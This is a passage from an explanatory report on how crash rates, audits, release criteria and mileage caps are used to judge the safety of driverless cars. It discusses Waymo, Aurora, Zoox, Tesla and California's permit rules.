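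Even with perfect records, crash counts can miss a modest decline in safety. Suppose version A has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's published average, and version B has a rate 20% higher. Over 10 million miles, A would average 6.7 injury crashes and B would average 8. Twelve or more crashes would be evidence at the usual 5% level that B was worse than A, but B has only about an 11% chance of having that many. It has a 31% chance of having six or fewer, which would make it look safer than A.

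Reliably detecting a 20% increase in the injury crash rate after a software update takes about 250 million miles, even if the previous version's rate is known exactly. At Waymo's recent pace of about 200 million miles a year, the fleet would have to run a single version for more than a year. The undetected increase would cause about 27 extra injury crashes a year at that pace. A series of such updates could erase much of a fleet's safety advantage without any single comparison showing a statistically significant change.

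Another error arises when a company compares several candidate versions and chooses the one with the lowest measured crash rate. That rate will tend to be below the version's true rate, because a version is more likely to be chosen if it had few crashes by chance. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Suppose four versions all have a true rate of 0.8 crashes per million miles and each drives 10 million miles. The expected count for each is 8 crashes, but by chance some will have more and others fewer. The lowest of the four counts averages 5.2, so the company would on average report a rate of 0.52 for the version it chose, 35% below the true rate.

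This bias shrinks as miles accumulate, unlike a bias in recording. If each version drove 100 million miles, the lowest count would average about 71 instead of 80, or about 11% too low. But companies are more likely to compare several candidates early on, when each has few miles. Zrnic and Fithian point out in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) that the usual confidence intervals are not valid for a winner chosen this way. The upper end of such an interval could therefore fall below a release threshold too often.

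*Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) separates forecasting errors from errors in choosing a version. Suppose version A averages 8 crashes over a given distance and B averages 7, but in a test over that distance A has 5 and B has 9. The company picks A and expects 5 crashes over the same distance. That forecast is 3 below A's average and 2 below the average for B, the better version. The difference between those errors is the 1 extra crash to expect from choosing A instead of B, which decision theorists call regret.

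The two mistakes have different remedies. In their simulations of randomized experiments, Berman and colleagues found that picking the best measured result was a good way to reduce regret. The company can therefore choose the version with the lowest count, but it should not use that count as a forecast. The simplest solution is to estimate the chosen version's rate again from new miles not used in the choice.

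If new miles are too expensive, the analyst can use cross-fitting instead. The analyst chooses a winner using one part of the data, estimates its rate from the other part, then swaps the parts and averages the results. Berman and colleagues found that this worked best when the options were similar, while the uncorrected estimate worked best when they were very different. Corrections can also make an estimate too variable to show whether the winner is worth deploying. With only 8 crashes per version, for example, splitting the data in half leaves about 4 in each part.

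An analyst can also pull each version's rate toward the fleet average, an approach that insurers have long used for customers with few claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* applies it to driverless cars, treating each software release as a possible sudden change in risk. In a simplified form of its model, a version with N crashes gets the weight

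Z = N × τ² ÷ (N × τ² + 1),

where τ measures how much the true rates of different versions usually vary. The rest of the weight goes to the fleet average, and the averaging uses logarithms of the rates.

If versions typically differ by about 30%, τ is about 0.3. A version with 5 crashes where the average is 8 gets a weight of 0.31, and its estimate rises to 6.9. That correction is sensible if the version was lucky. But the estimate for a version with 12 crashes would fall to 9.9, so a real 50% deterioration would look like a 23% one. A company that uses this method to correct optimistic forecasts should also check the unadjusted counts for warning signs.

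Zhao and colleagues describe another approach, software reliability growth models, which extrapolate the trend in failures as developers find and correct faults. These can make good use of sparse data while the software is improving. But the trend from past corrections is poor evidence about an update that introduces a new fault, and that is the kind of update it is most important to catch before release.

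### Audits and independent coding

The most direct way to reduce counting errors is to have people check a random sample. In the near-crash illustration, the detector flags 290 events per million miles, of which 90 are real. If experts watch video of 200 randomly chosen flagged events, they will find about 62 real near-crashes. They can then estimate that about 90 of the 290 events are real, give or take 19. This check takes a few days and removes most of the error, which driving another 100 million miles would not reduce.

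Missed events are much harder to audit. The same detector misses 10 near-crashes per million miles, and finding them requires searching the driving it didn't flag. Someone would have to watch 100,000 randomly chosen miles, on average, to find one, which is 4,000 hours of video at 25 mph. The *VZCrash* test has the same limitation, because the researchers reviewed only the 1,000 episodes that their models rated most likely to be crashes. Their count of 143 crashes would leave out any crash that every model rated as harmless.

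For injury crashes, it is more practical to compare the company's records with an independent list. If insurers or the police know of 100 injury crashes involving the fleet and the company has recorded 90 of them, it is probably recording about 90% of such crashes. This estimate will be too high if crashes missing from one list tend to be missing from the other, as when nobody reports an injury.

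Using several people to classify each crash reduces individual mistakes. Suppose 577 crashes don't belong in a count and each reader wrongly includes 10% of them. One reader would add about 58 crashes. If three readers make their mistakes independently and the majority decides, they would add only 2.8%, or about 16. But when a narrative leaves out that an airbag fired, all three readers will probably make the same mistake, and their agreement will wrongly suggest that the classification is right. Independent classification therefore works best when readers can also see video, police reports or other evidence that the company didn't summarize.

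Software can read more crash reports than people can, but its errors can distort the count. *Identification of Potentially Misclassified Crash Narratives using Machine Learning* (2025) tested models on police-style descriptions of intersection crashes, and the best one had a false positive rate of 11.0% and a false negative rate of 12.7%. Suppose a model made errors at those rates on the IIHS crashes, where human readers classed 159 as possibly reportable and 577 as not. It would miss about 20 of the 159 and wrongly add about 63 others, for a total of 202. The count would be 27% too high, mainly because the non-reportable group is much larger. Having people check every crash the model includes would remove most of the excess, and they would read about 200 reports instead of 736.

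### Ranges, margins and rules set in advance

Some errors will remain after any audit, so the analyst needs to show how much they could change the result. The RAVE checklist by Scanlon and colleagues recommends repeating the analysis under different assumptions, or choosing assumptions that make the driverless system look less safe than it probably is. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes bounds that widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. If a fleet has an observed ratio of 0.8, the true ratio could be as high as 0.89 if 10% of its crashes are missing, and as high as 1.14 if 30% are missing. The upper bound reaches 1 when 20% are missing, so the company's case depends on whether it can show that it misses fewer than that.

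The same paper describes the E-value, a measure of how strong a hidden difference between two groups would have to be to explain a result. For a ratio R above 1, it is

E = R + √(R × (R − 1)).

A 20% reduction corresponds to R = 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25, and an E-value of 1.8. A hidden factor such as quieter streets could explain the whole reduction if it had a 1.8-fold association with both driverless operation and crash risk. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes has an E-value of almost 11, and it is hard to think of a single factor that strong. However, the E-value doesn't account for missing records, and several moderate factors could act together.

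A company can allow for possible errors by requiring a margin in its release rule. If it might miss up to 20% of its injury crashes and the human benchmark might be up to 15% too high, the true ratio could be as much as 1.15 ÷ 0.8, or 1.44, times the observed one. To rule out a fleet worse than human drivers, the upper end of the observed ratio's interval would have to be below 0.70 instead of 1. Waymo's injury result is well within that limit, with an upper end of 0.21.

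The margin can also hold back a system that is safer than human drivers, but by a smaller amount. If a fleet's true ratio is 0.8 and its records are perfect, its interval will settle around 0.8 as it drives further, and it will almost never pass. At a human rate of 4 injury crashes per million miles, every 50 million miles that people drive in place of the fleet would result in 40 more injury crashes. Better records allow a smaller margin, so paying for an audit can lead to the earlier release of a good system as well as help stop a bad one.

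The company can also easily undermine a margin by choosing its definitions after seeing the results. Suppose a system that should fail has a 5% chance of passing under each of four reasonable definitions of a crash. If the results were independent, it would have about a 19% chance of passing under at least one. The definitions would share many crashes, so the real chance would be lower, but still above 5%. Checking the results every month and releasing the system the first time it passes has a similar effect, because the system gets many chances to pass by luck.

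Companies can avoid adjusting their methods to suit their results by fixing the definitions, benchmark, threshold and dates of the analysis in advance. Waymo says it publishes its benchmarks and methods first, and evaluates an outcome once a calculation shows it has enough miles to find a significant difference. Lin and colleagues propose writing an "evaluation contract" before anyone interprets the data, stating what the evidence should measure, where, and against what comparison. An outsider could then see whether the company had changed its method in its own favor.

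A company can't anticipate everything when it makes such a commitment. If it had fixed its definition of a crash before June 2025, it would have had to revise the definition when the federal reporting threshold changed. In that situation, it can publish the results under both definitions for as long as it has the data for both. Committing early also doesn't make the definition a good one. If the company records only 75% of its injury crashes, the dangerous fleet will pass the threshold no matter when the company chose it.

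## How companies decide to release a driverless system

Waymo sets its targets before it reviews a new release, so it cannot easily adjust them to suit the results. It does not publish the target numbers, but it has published its criteria, who applies them, and what limits those reviewers can place on an approval, most fully in the 2025 paper by Favarò and colleagues.

A release review has to establish an "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how the industry and its regulators define safety. The reviewers judge whether the residual risk, which remains after the company has applied its safety measures, is acceptable for that particular release. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company conducts a review before safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas and changes of vehicle.

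### Waymo's twelve criteria

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be, and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each written requirement |
| Collision avoidance testing | How well it avoids crashes that others cause, compared with the attentive NIEON driver model |
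| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and unnecessary slowing |
| Rules of the road | How often the cars break traffic rules |
| Vulnerable road users | Behavior near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations likely to injure someone badly, and how often engineers discover new ones |
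| Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, judged by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
| Risk management | Known risks that remain above "very low", and whether staff resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Whether staff can spot new dangers on the road and suspend the service |

Some of these criteria measure the company's work as much as the car's driving. For system safety, for example, Waymo tracks the percentage of planned analyses its engineers have finished. Event rates matter most in the four criteria from predicted collision risk to vulnerable road users.

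To assess predicted collision risk, Waymo estimates how many crashes per million miles the release would have at each severity level and compares these rates with an adjusted human benchmark. Reviewers consider how confident they can be in the difference, how the car behaves in particular kinds of encounter, and whether the release is worse than earlier ones.

Comparing a release with earlier ones can set a much stricter standard than comparing it with human drivers. A release with 1 injury crash per million miles would be more than 70% below Waymo's current human benchmark of 3.77, but about 50% above the fleet's published average of 0.67. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes both standards. Positive risk balance requires less risk than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver, while GAMAB, a French acronym, requires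 a new system to improve on existing ones. Waymo makes both comparisons, but Favarò and colleagues do not specify how much worse than the previous release a new one would have to be to block its approval.

The impeded progress criterion covers driverless cars that get in the way of others. Waymo distinguishes a stop, from which the car recovers, from a stranding, after which someone has to retrieve it. One possible measure is total duration divided by exposure, so ten one-minute stops would count the same as one ten-minute stop. Waymo sets separate targets for places near high-speed routes, for delays to other vehicles, and for trips that end with a stranded car. It also estimates how many crashes the stops might contribute to. Without this criterion, a developer could lower its predicted crash rate by making the car stop whenever it was unsure, and ignore the problems this caused others.

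Engineers turn each traffic law into testable requirements, and the release must reach a minimum score in each group of scenarios. For the rules it considers most important, Waymo also estimates violations per mile or the share of encounters the car handles correctly. These two measures can give very different impressions. If a car comes to ten closed railroad crossings in a million miles and drives through one, it has only one violation per million miles but fails at 10% of the crossings. Reviewers also examine a sample of individual violations, since some are much more dangerous than others.

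The criterion for vulnerable road users brings together the results about them from the other criteria. It matters because the overall crash rate can fall while the danger to one group grows. Suppose one release has 100 injury crashes, 5 of them with pedestrians, and the next has 90 over the same distance, 10 of them with pedestrians. The overall rate has fallen by 10%, but the rate for pedestrians has doubled. Reviewers also consider how often the cars met pedestrians and cyclists, because a release tested mostly on empty streets may have few such crashes just for that reason. Waymo has numerical targets for this criterion too, but the final assessment is qualitative.

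### Combining real and simulated crashes

Companies predict a new release's crash rate using real crashes from driverless operation of earlier releases and crashes from supervised tests of the new one, including simulated crashes that the supervisor may have prevented. Engineers can also run the new software through recordings of entire past drives. Waymo explained in 2020 that this is easy to do on a very large scale, but that supervised driving is more credible because the new software actually controls the car for nearly the whole trip.

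The decision can depend on how the company weights these sources. Suppose earlier releases had 40 contacts in 20 million driverless miles, or 2 per million. The new release has driven 2 million supervised miles, with 2 real contacts and 6 simulated ones, or 4 per million. Pooling all the data gives 48 contacts in 22 million miles, or about 2.2 per million, which hides most of the possible increase. The new release's own rate of 4 per million has a 95% interval from about 1.7 to 7.9, so the release may be no worse than its predecessors.

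The weight given to data from earlier releases should depend on how much the system has changed since then. Favarò and colleagues include data from earlier releases that "remain behaviorally relevant", but they give no formula for weighting them.

The mix of sources changes as a fleet grows. Favaro and colleagues expect a company to rely on supervised driving and simulation before launch and more on its driverless record afterwards. In the Phoenix data that Waymo published in 2020, about 99% of the miles had a supervisor on board, so the estimate depended heavily on what engineers thought would have happened without one. With more than 271 million driverless miles, Waymo can now base much of its prediction on observed crashes.

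Even a company with an extensive driverless record may depend on supervised tests and simulation for its riskiest decisions, those that take the system furthest from what it has done before.

### Who approves a release

Each of Waymo's methods has an owner, a technical expert who recommends targets for it and writes a report on each release. A steering committee of senior technical staff and managers reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets and, after receiving the recommendation, decides whether to release the system. In 2020, the board's members were executives from the safety, engineering and product teams.

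A separate team of safety specialists writes Waymo's safety case, the structured argument that this process keeps risk acceptably low. The team did not develop the methods it describes, which should help it notice weak assumptions, and another reviewer checks its work for bias. The specialists and the reviewer may be rigorous and honest, and they have good reason to fear a serious crash, but they all work for Waymo, which earns money by putting cars on the road.

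No formula combines the twelve results, so the committee and the board have to use judgment. Favarò and colleagues consider it impossible at present to reduce such different risks to a single number. Relying on judgment is sensible because a low crash rate does not make up for a security flaw that would let an attacker disable every car, and passing every written requirement does not make up for a high crash rate.

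None of Waymo's twelve criteria has formal priority over the others, and one failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable by itself. But a single event can be enough to block a release or restrict cars already in service. Favarò and colleagues write that both have happened, though they do not describe the events. Waymo also uses measures outside the twelve criteria. It usually introduces a new method for information only and may make it a formal criterion later.

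### Limiting the miles

The board can approve a release with conditions. It can exclude some of the roads or weather the developers wanted to include, such as denser fog. It can also limit the release to part of the fleet at first, cap the fleet's total miles, and divide those miles among cities. It can allow fewer miles in a city with heavier rain if the system's performance in rain is uncertain.

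These limits work because

expected events = event rate × permitted miles.

Suppose a company predicts 0.8 injury crashes per million miles for a new release, but the true rate is 2.4. The company will pause the release if there are so many crashes that, if the prediction were correct, the chance of seeing at least that many would be less than 5%.

| Permitted miles | Expected injury crashes, as predicted | Expected injury crashes, at the true rate | Crashes that trigger a pause | Chance of a pause at the true rate |
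|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.8 | 2.4 | 3 | 43% |
| 5 million | 4 | 12 | 9 | 85% |
| 20 million | 16 | 48 | 24 | over 99% |

If a company has misjudged the safety of a release, a cap of 1 million miles keeps the expected number of crashes low, but the company will probably not discover its mistake. With a cap of 20 million miles it almost certainly will, but only after about 24 injury crashes. Raising the cap in steps gives the company a chance to discover a large error while few cars are using the release.

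A low cap is especially useful when there is little evidence about severe harm, because evidence too weak to justify a large fleet may still be good enough for a very small one. The Phoenix data were consistent with a rate of severe contacts as high as 0.49 per million miles. At that rate, a fleet would average about 24 severe contacts in 50 million miles, but only 0.05 in 100,000.

Capping the miles driven under each release does not limit the total harm across releases. If a company approved ten releases in succession, each with a cap of 5 million miles and a true rate of 2.4 injury crashes per million miles, the expected total would be 120 injury crashes. To limit total harm, the company would also have to restrict the fleet's combined miles across releases, or require better evidence each time it raised the cap.

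### What Waymo has not published

Favarò and colleagues leave out the numerical targets. They argue that the industry and regulators will need to agree on minimum benchmarks, but should first agree on which measures to use. Agreeing on measures first is a reasonable way to develop a common standard, but it doesn't justify Waymo's withholding the targets it already uses. Waymo has published its human benchmarks and papers on how it sets some of its targets, so outsiders can find out what the company compares a release with, but not how much better the release has to be or how confident the company must be that it is that much better.

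Outsiders do not know the passing scores for traffic rules, the permitted rate of improper stops or the mileage caps, and they have no list of releases that failed. They cannot tell whether a release passed easily or barely, whether the company relaxed a target after a bad result, or whether the targets are so lenient that almost any release would pass.

Even for a specific launch, the public evidence can be thin. In early 2022, as it prepared to remove the safety drivers from its cars in San Francisco, Waymo wrote that it had driven more than 2.7 million autonomous miles in the city the year before. It didn't say how many crashes, takeovers or simulated collisions there had been. By Waymo's current benchmarks, human drivers would average about 18 injury crashes over that distance, so a count of real and simulated injury crashes would have been informative. Human drivers would average only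 about one serious-injury crash, so even a record of no such crashes would have been weak evidence about their rate.

Outsiders can check the fleet's crash rate after release. Waymo's low rate is good evidence that its release decisions have worked out well on average. It is weaker evidence about the targets, because a good driving system would have a low crash rate even if the review would also have approved a bad one. Comparing each release's predicted crash rate with its actual rate would be a more direct test, but Waymo has not published its predictions.

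### Aurora's driverless trucks

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published the structure of its safety case. The main claims in it are that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. Aurora began driverless commercial trucking in 2025. The crash and mileage figures it gives investors cover the period since then, so they could not have informed the decision to launch.

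Aurora's *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports 100,000 driverless miles by October 2025, and its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2026) reports 250,000 by January 2026. By April 2026, Aurora had driven more than 370,000 driverless miles, still with "zero Aurora Driver-attributed collisions".

That count is narrower than a crash rate, because it leaves out any collision that Aurora attributes to someone else. It is also not very surprising. At the national rate of 3.3 police-recorded crashed vehicles per million miles, human drivers would average about 1.2 crashes over 370,000 miles. If half of those were their fault, they would have about a 54% chance of causing none. The national rate covers all vehicles and roads, and a truck that stays mostly on highways would probably have fewer crashes.

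Aurora also uses "driverless" for trips with an observer on board. Aurora's *1Q26 Shareholder Letter* (2026) says the company planned for its new trucks to run "without a partner-requested observer". Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3* (2025) reported that, in late 2025, freight runs with nobody in the cab were still planned for the second quarter of 2026. If the observers never intervened, their presence does not make the miles less relevant to driverless operation, but the mileage totals alone do not show whether they intervened.

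The new trucks entered service in July 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). For this release, Aurora already had published driverless miles, but they came from different trucks with older hardware. It had also extended driverless operation to rain, fog and heavy wind, and it told investors it believed the system was "sufficiently generalized" to expand across the southern US. It did not include a crash rate for the new conditions with that statement.

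The planned expansion is large compared with this record. According to Aurora (2026), the company that equips the new trucks expected to reach a production rate of 1,000 a year in October. If 1,000 trucks each drove 100,000 miles a year, they would cover 370,000 miles in less than a day and a half. Having no attributed collisions over that distance is compatible with a rate of up to 8.1 per million miles, or about 810 a year for such a fleet. The true number is probably much lower, but there are too few published miles to show that, so the case for expansion must rest mostly on evidence Aurora has not published.

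Aurora is also preparing to enter other markets. In August 2026, Aurora and Kodiak received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). Aurora's partner Volvo plans to begin driverless operation with Aurora's system in early 2027.

### Zoox's purpose-built robotaxi

Amazon's Zoox has built a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, so testing with a supervisor in a conventional driver's seat has to take place in another vehicle. The most relevant evidence would come from Zoox's demonstration rides, which used the robotaxi itself with no driver. In its letter permitting these rides, NHTSA limited them to listed areas and routes.

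Zoox needed an exemption from federal vehicle standards that assume a human driver before it could charge for rides. It applied in August 2025 with nine appendices of supporting material, but asked NHTSA to keep parts of them confidential, and the public versions are redacted. The agency's summary in Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) contains no mileage or crash rates. Without the mileage, outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate from Zoox's federal crash reports.

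NHTSA (2026) granted the two-year exemption on July 31, 2026, accepting that the vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that met all the standards. That comparison concerned equipment such as brakes, mirrors and windshield wipers, and it does not establish how often the automated driving system crashes. According to Carrier Management (2026), the NHTSA official who announced the decision was confident about the equipment but said the agency still wanted "to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately".

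Zoox argued in its application for the demonstration rides that it can "swiftly and completely resolve" any safety problem because it keeps control of its vehicles. That control is an advantage over selling cars to the public, and it makes a gradual rollout safer. But Zoox can only resolve problems it has noticed, and a rare fault may not appear until the fleet is much larger.

Zoox may now deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year. It planned to start with paid rides in Las Vegas and still needed state permits for paid service in California (Tolomia, 2026, *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*). Transport Topics' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis* reported that the company had also recently recalled its software because of a problem with driving in heavy smoke. A crash rate measured in clear weather would probably not have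 revealed that problem.

### Tesla's supervised miles and robotaxis

Tesla has far more mileage than the others, but most of it comes from customers who supervise the system in their own cars. The company claims that these cars have one ninth as many major collisions as human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla.

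Even if that figure is correct, it measures a person and a system driving together. Suppose human drivers have 1.8 major collisions per million miles and supervised Teslas have 0.2. If the customers also prevent one major collision every 100,000 miles, the system would have about 10.2 per million without them, nearly six times the human rate. Tesla's number could be good evidence that supervised driving is safe but almost no evidence about driverless operation. To forecast driverless safety from it, Tesla would need to estimate how many takeovers prevented a crash, as Waymo did in Phoenix.

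The mix of roads also matters. According to the newsletter Motorhead, city streets accounted for 36% of these miles in Tesla's November 2025 report and 42% in its October 2026 report. Motorhead also counts 950 airbag crashes on all roads in the first nine months of 2026 and argues that crashes have increased faster than miles. If so, Tesla's supervised safety record has worsened, but a change in roads or customers may be the reason. The crash trend is therefore no better as a measure of the driverless system than Tesla's own comparison.

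Tesla's robotaxis are closer to driverless driving. The service opened in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in the front seat of each car. *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reports that Tesla moved monitors into cars that followed behind in January 2026 and later removed most of those too. Staff can still occasionally control a car remotely. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the Austin fleet appeared to be fully autonomous by August.

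In July 2026, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). This was about six months after Tesla began removing the monitors from the cars, so the record could support further expansion but not the initial decision to remove them. It is also unclear what "notable" means. Even if it includes every injury crash, human drivers at Waymo's benchmark rate for Austin would average only 1.2 such crashes over that distance, with about a 29% chance of none.

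Dow objects that government records listed at least 17 robotaxi crashes by May. That is a good reason to ask Tesla for a definition. But the 17 include crashes from supervised driving, so they do not disprove the claim, and dividing 17 by 380,000 miles would not give a driverless crash rate.

Tesla passed 1 million unsupervised miles in early September and began service with the Cybercab, its purpose-built robotaxi, at about the same time. Two months later, Cybercabs had been in eight crashes (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). That would be 16 crashes per million miles if they had driven 500,000 miles, or 2 if they had driven 4 million. The count includes crashes of any severity, so neither rate would be comparable with the injury-crash rate for human drivers.

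### Should a safety case outweigh crash rates?

Developers without a long driverless record have a good argument for relying on a safety case. They have to decide on their first release before they have any driverless outcomes, and supervised testing can't measure a death rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) makes a similar point about industry standards, arguing that calculating the required test driving for a highly automated car the same way as for a driver-assistance system produces a target no company could reach.

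A safety case can also cover dangers that have not yet caused a crash. Engineers can show that a car has backup brakes, or that it stops safely when a sensor fails, without waiting for a failure in traffic. Event rates from past driving cannot show what would happen if someone hacked the fleet.

Without measured outcomes, a safety case rests on the developer's own judgment. The developer chooses the claims, the evidence and the standard for accepting them. In September 2026, Kodiak described the safety case for its driverless long-haul trucks as 93% complete, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). That figure doesn't show how close the trucks are to being ready, because the remaining 7% could be paperwork or could concern braking on wet roads. Even at 100%, Kodiak will have finished only the work it set itself, which may have left something out.

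An independent reviewer with full access to the evidence could correct some of this bias, and could do so far better than a member of the public reading redacted documents. But the reviewer would still be judging a prediction. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment* calculates risk from predicted crash rates weighted by crash severity, so a claim that the risk is acceptable depends on those predictions.

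Favarò and colleagues call choosing between overall rates and evidence about particular situations a "false choice", and they are right that a developer needs both. When the two conflict, however, a bad measured rate should override the safety case. Suppose the safety case predicts 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, and the fleet has 12 in its first 10 million miles instead of the expected 5. If the prediction were correct, the chance of 12 or more would be less than 1%. Unless the count is wrong, the safety case very likely contains an error, however carefully the company documented it.

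A good event rate should not override the safety case. Ten million miles without an injury would be strong evidence about ordinary driving, but it would not make up for an unprotected communications link or an untested response to brake failure. The safety case deserves the most weight before a company's first driverless miles, when mistakes in it are hardest to detect. The company should therefore start with a very small fleet and publish the crash rate it expects and the miles it drives, so that others can check whether the safety case was right.

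## How regulators use mileage and crash rates

Regulators can require companies to disclose the mileage and crash data that Waymo publishes voluntarily, and they can keep a company off the roads. California sets a minimum number of test miles, and an EU regulation suggests a maximum death rate. British law sets a driving standard without a number, and the US government mostly acts after vehicles are in use. None of these regimes bases approval on a measured crash rate, and a new fleet has usually driven too few miles to have a reliable one.

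### California's permits

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether an automated vehicle may use public roads. It issues separate permits for supervised testing, driverless testing and deployment, which covers use by the public and paid transport of people or goods. Under the DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text Article 3.7 Express Terms* (2026), before any testing on public roads, a company must test the vehicle in controlled conditions that resemble its operational design domain and reasonably conclude that it is safe to operate in that domain.

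A robotaxi company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger carriers. Under a 2020 decision, the commission runs separate programs for pilots and for paid service, with and without a human driver. The company must first hold the matching DMV permit. For driverless service, it must also file a passenger safety plan and report on its trips every quarter, but the decision sets no maximum crash rate. The DMV's latest rules leave the commission's requirements unchanged, according to the law firm Covington's analysis, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

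The DMV adopted those rules on April 28, 2026, a year after publishing its first draft. Some provisions took effect at once and others over the following months, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The rules opened the state to driverless trucks. The final text also includes minimum test distances for driverless testing, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, and for deployment, in its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

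| Stage | Cars | Heavy trucks | Low-speed vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised miles before driverless testing | 50,000 | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Driverless test miles before driverless deployment | 50,000 | 500,000 | 10,000 |
| Further test miles before a major change to a driverless permit | 25,000 | 250,000 | 10,000 |

California requires 100,000 test miles before a driverless car can be deployed and a million before a heavy truck can. Truck developers can drive up to 400,000 of the 500,000 miles at each of the two stages in other states, which leaves 200,000 in California, according to Inside Global Tech, Covington's technology blog. The out-of-state roads must be the same as, or comparable to, those where the truck is intended to operate in California. The California DMV's final statement of reasons defines "comparable" by similarities in road type, speed, climate, signs and markings.

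Car developers get no credit for miles driven outside California. A company with 100 million driverless miles in Phoenix would start its first Californian application from zero, while a truck developer could drive 80% of its required miles elsewhere. The difference makes little statistical sense, but it may exist because the 500,000 miles required of truck developers cost much more to drive than the 50,000 required of car developers.

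### What a company must file

An applicant for a driverless deployment permit must certify its mileage and file its federal crash reports from the past year, along with records of hard braking and of cars stranded in traffic lanes. The company also describes its safety case, which covers faults, design limits, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations, and certifies that it is satisfied the vehicles are safe.

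The crash reports in the application cover one year, but the mileage is a total with no such time limit. A company might have driven 300,000 test miles over three years, with 100,000 of those miles and two crashes in the last year. Dividing the two crashes by the total mileage gives 6.7 crashes per million miles, but the rate for that year was 20. This error makes a long testing program look safer than it was, though the DMV can ask for more data and correct it.

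For the safety case, the California DMV asks for a description of the evidence rather than all of it, which it calls potentially "highly technical and voluminous". The DMV says in its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) that this approach "preserves the self-certification model". It may have outside experts review the description, under a duty of confidentiality. An earlier draft listed the expected fleet size among the details a company might include, which would help the department estimate how many people the fleet might hurt.

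The DMV must approve a complete application if it is satisfied from the material that the system poses no "unreasonable risk of accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". The rules do not define unreasonable risk, as Inside Global Tech notes, and they set no maximum crash rate, so the DMV can refuse a system that has a dangerous fault even if it has had few crashes. But applicants can't know what rate would lead to a refusal, and the public can't check whether the department treats two companies alike.

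### What 50,000 miles can show

In the IIHS study, human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles on roads other than freeways. The table applies that rate to California's minimum distances. The rate is a rough guide for trucks, which use different roads.

| Test distance | Average crashes at the human rate | Chance of no crashes at the human rate | 95% upper bound after no crashes, per million miles |
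|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 miles | 0.10 | 90% | 120 |
| 50,000 miles | 0.20 | 82% | 60 |
| 100,000 miles | 0.41 | 67% | 30 |
| 500,000 miles | 2.0 | 13% | 6.0 |
| 1 million miles | 4.1 | 2% | 3.0 |

A car that drives 50,000 miles without a crash could still have a crash rate nearly 15 times the human rate. A fleet with five times the human crash rate would have about a 36% chance of driving that far without a crash. A fleet would have to drive about 740,000 miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher than the human one. At its recent pace, Waymo's fleet drives 50,000 miles in a little over two hours.

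The table also makes the combined totals look like stronger evidence than they are, because supervisors may have prevented crashes during half of the miles. There are far too few miles to assess death rates, since human drivers at the national rate would average 0.012 deaths in a million miles.

The minimum works better for finding bad systems. Two police-reportable crashes by a fleet in 50,000 miles would be strong evidence of a problem, because human drivers would have two or more over that distance less than 2% of the time. The test should also expose frequent faults. A fault that appears once every 10,000 miles on average has a 99% chance of appearing in 50,000 miles, but one that appears once in a million miles has about a 5% chance.

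The value of the required test miles as evidence also depends on where and in what conditions the company drives. Cars must cover their minimum mileage "throughout" the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to operate, but the rules do not say how to divide the miles. If 1% of a 50,000-mile test takes place in fog, the car will have driven only 500 miles in it. The rule for trucks adds that supervised testing must take place in all of these conditions, though it sets no distance for each.

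A minimum of 740,000 miles would give the DMV better evidence, but 20 test cars driving 100 miles a day would need about a year to reach it, compared with 25 days for the current 50,000. The delay would mostly hurt new companies, and the extra miles would still provide no evidence about deaths. The current minimum is defensible as an entry test, as long as neither the company nor the department presents it as proof of safety.

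### After California approves

A deployment permit has no expiry date. The company must apply again to add a vehicle model, a type of road or a new area, raise the top speed by more than 15 mph, change its operating hours, or drive in conditions it had excluded. New software is not on the list, so a company can replace the version that drove the test miles without driving the minimum again, as long as the update makes none of the listed changes. This avoids delaying safety fixes, but the permit can then cover software that has not driven the minimum.

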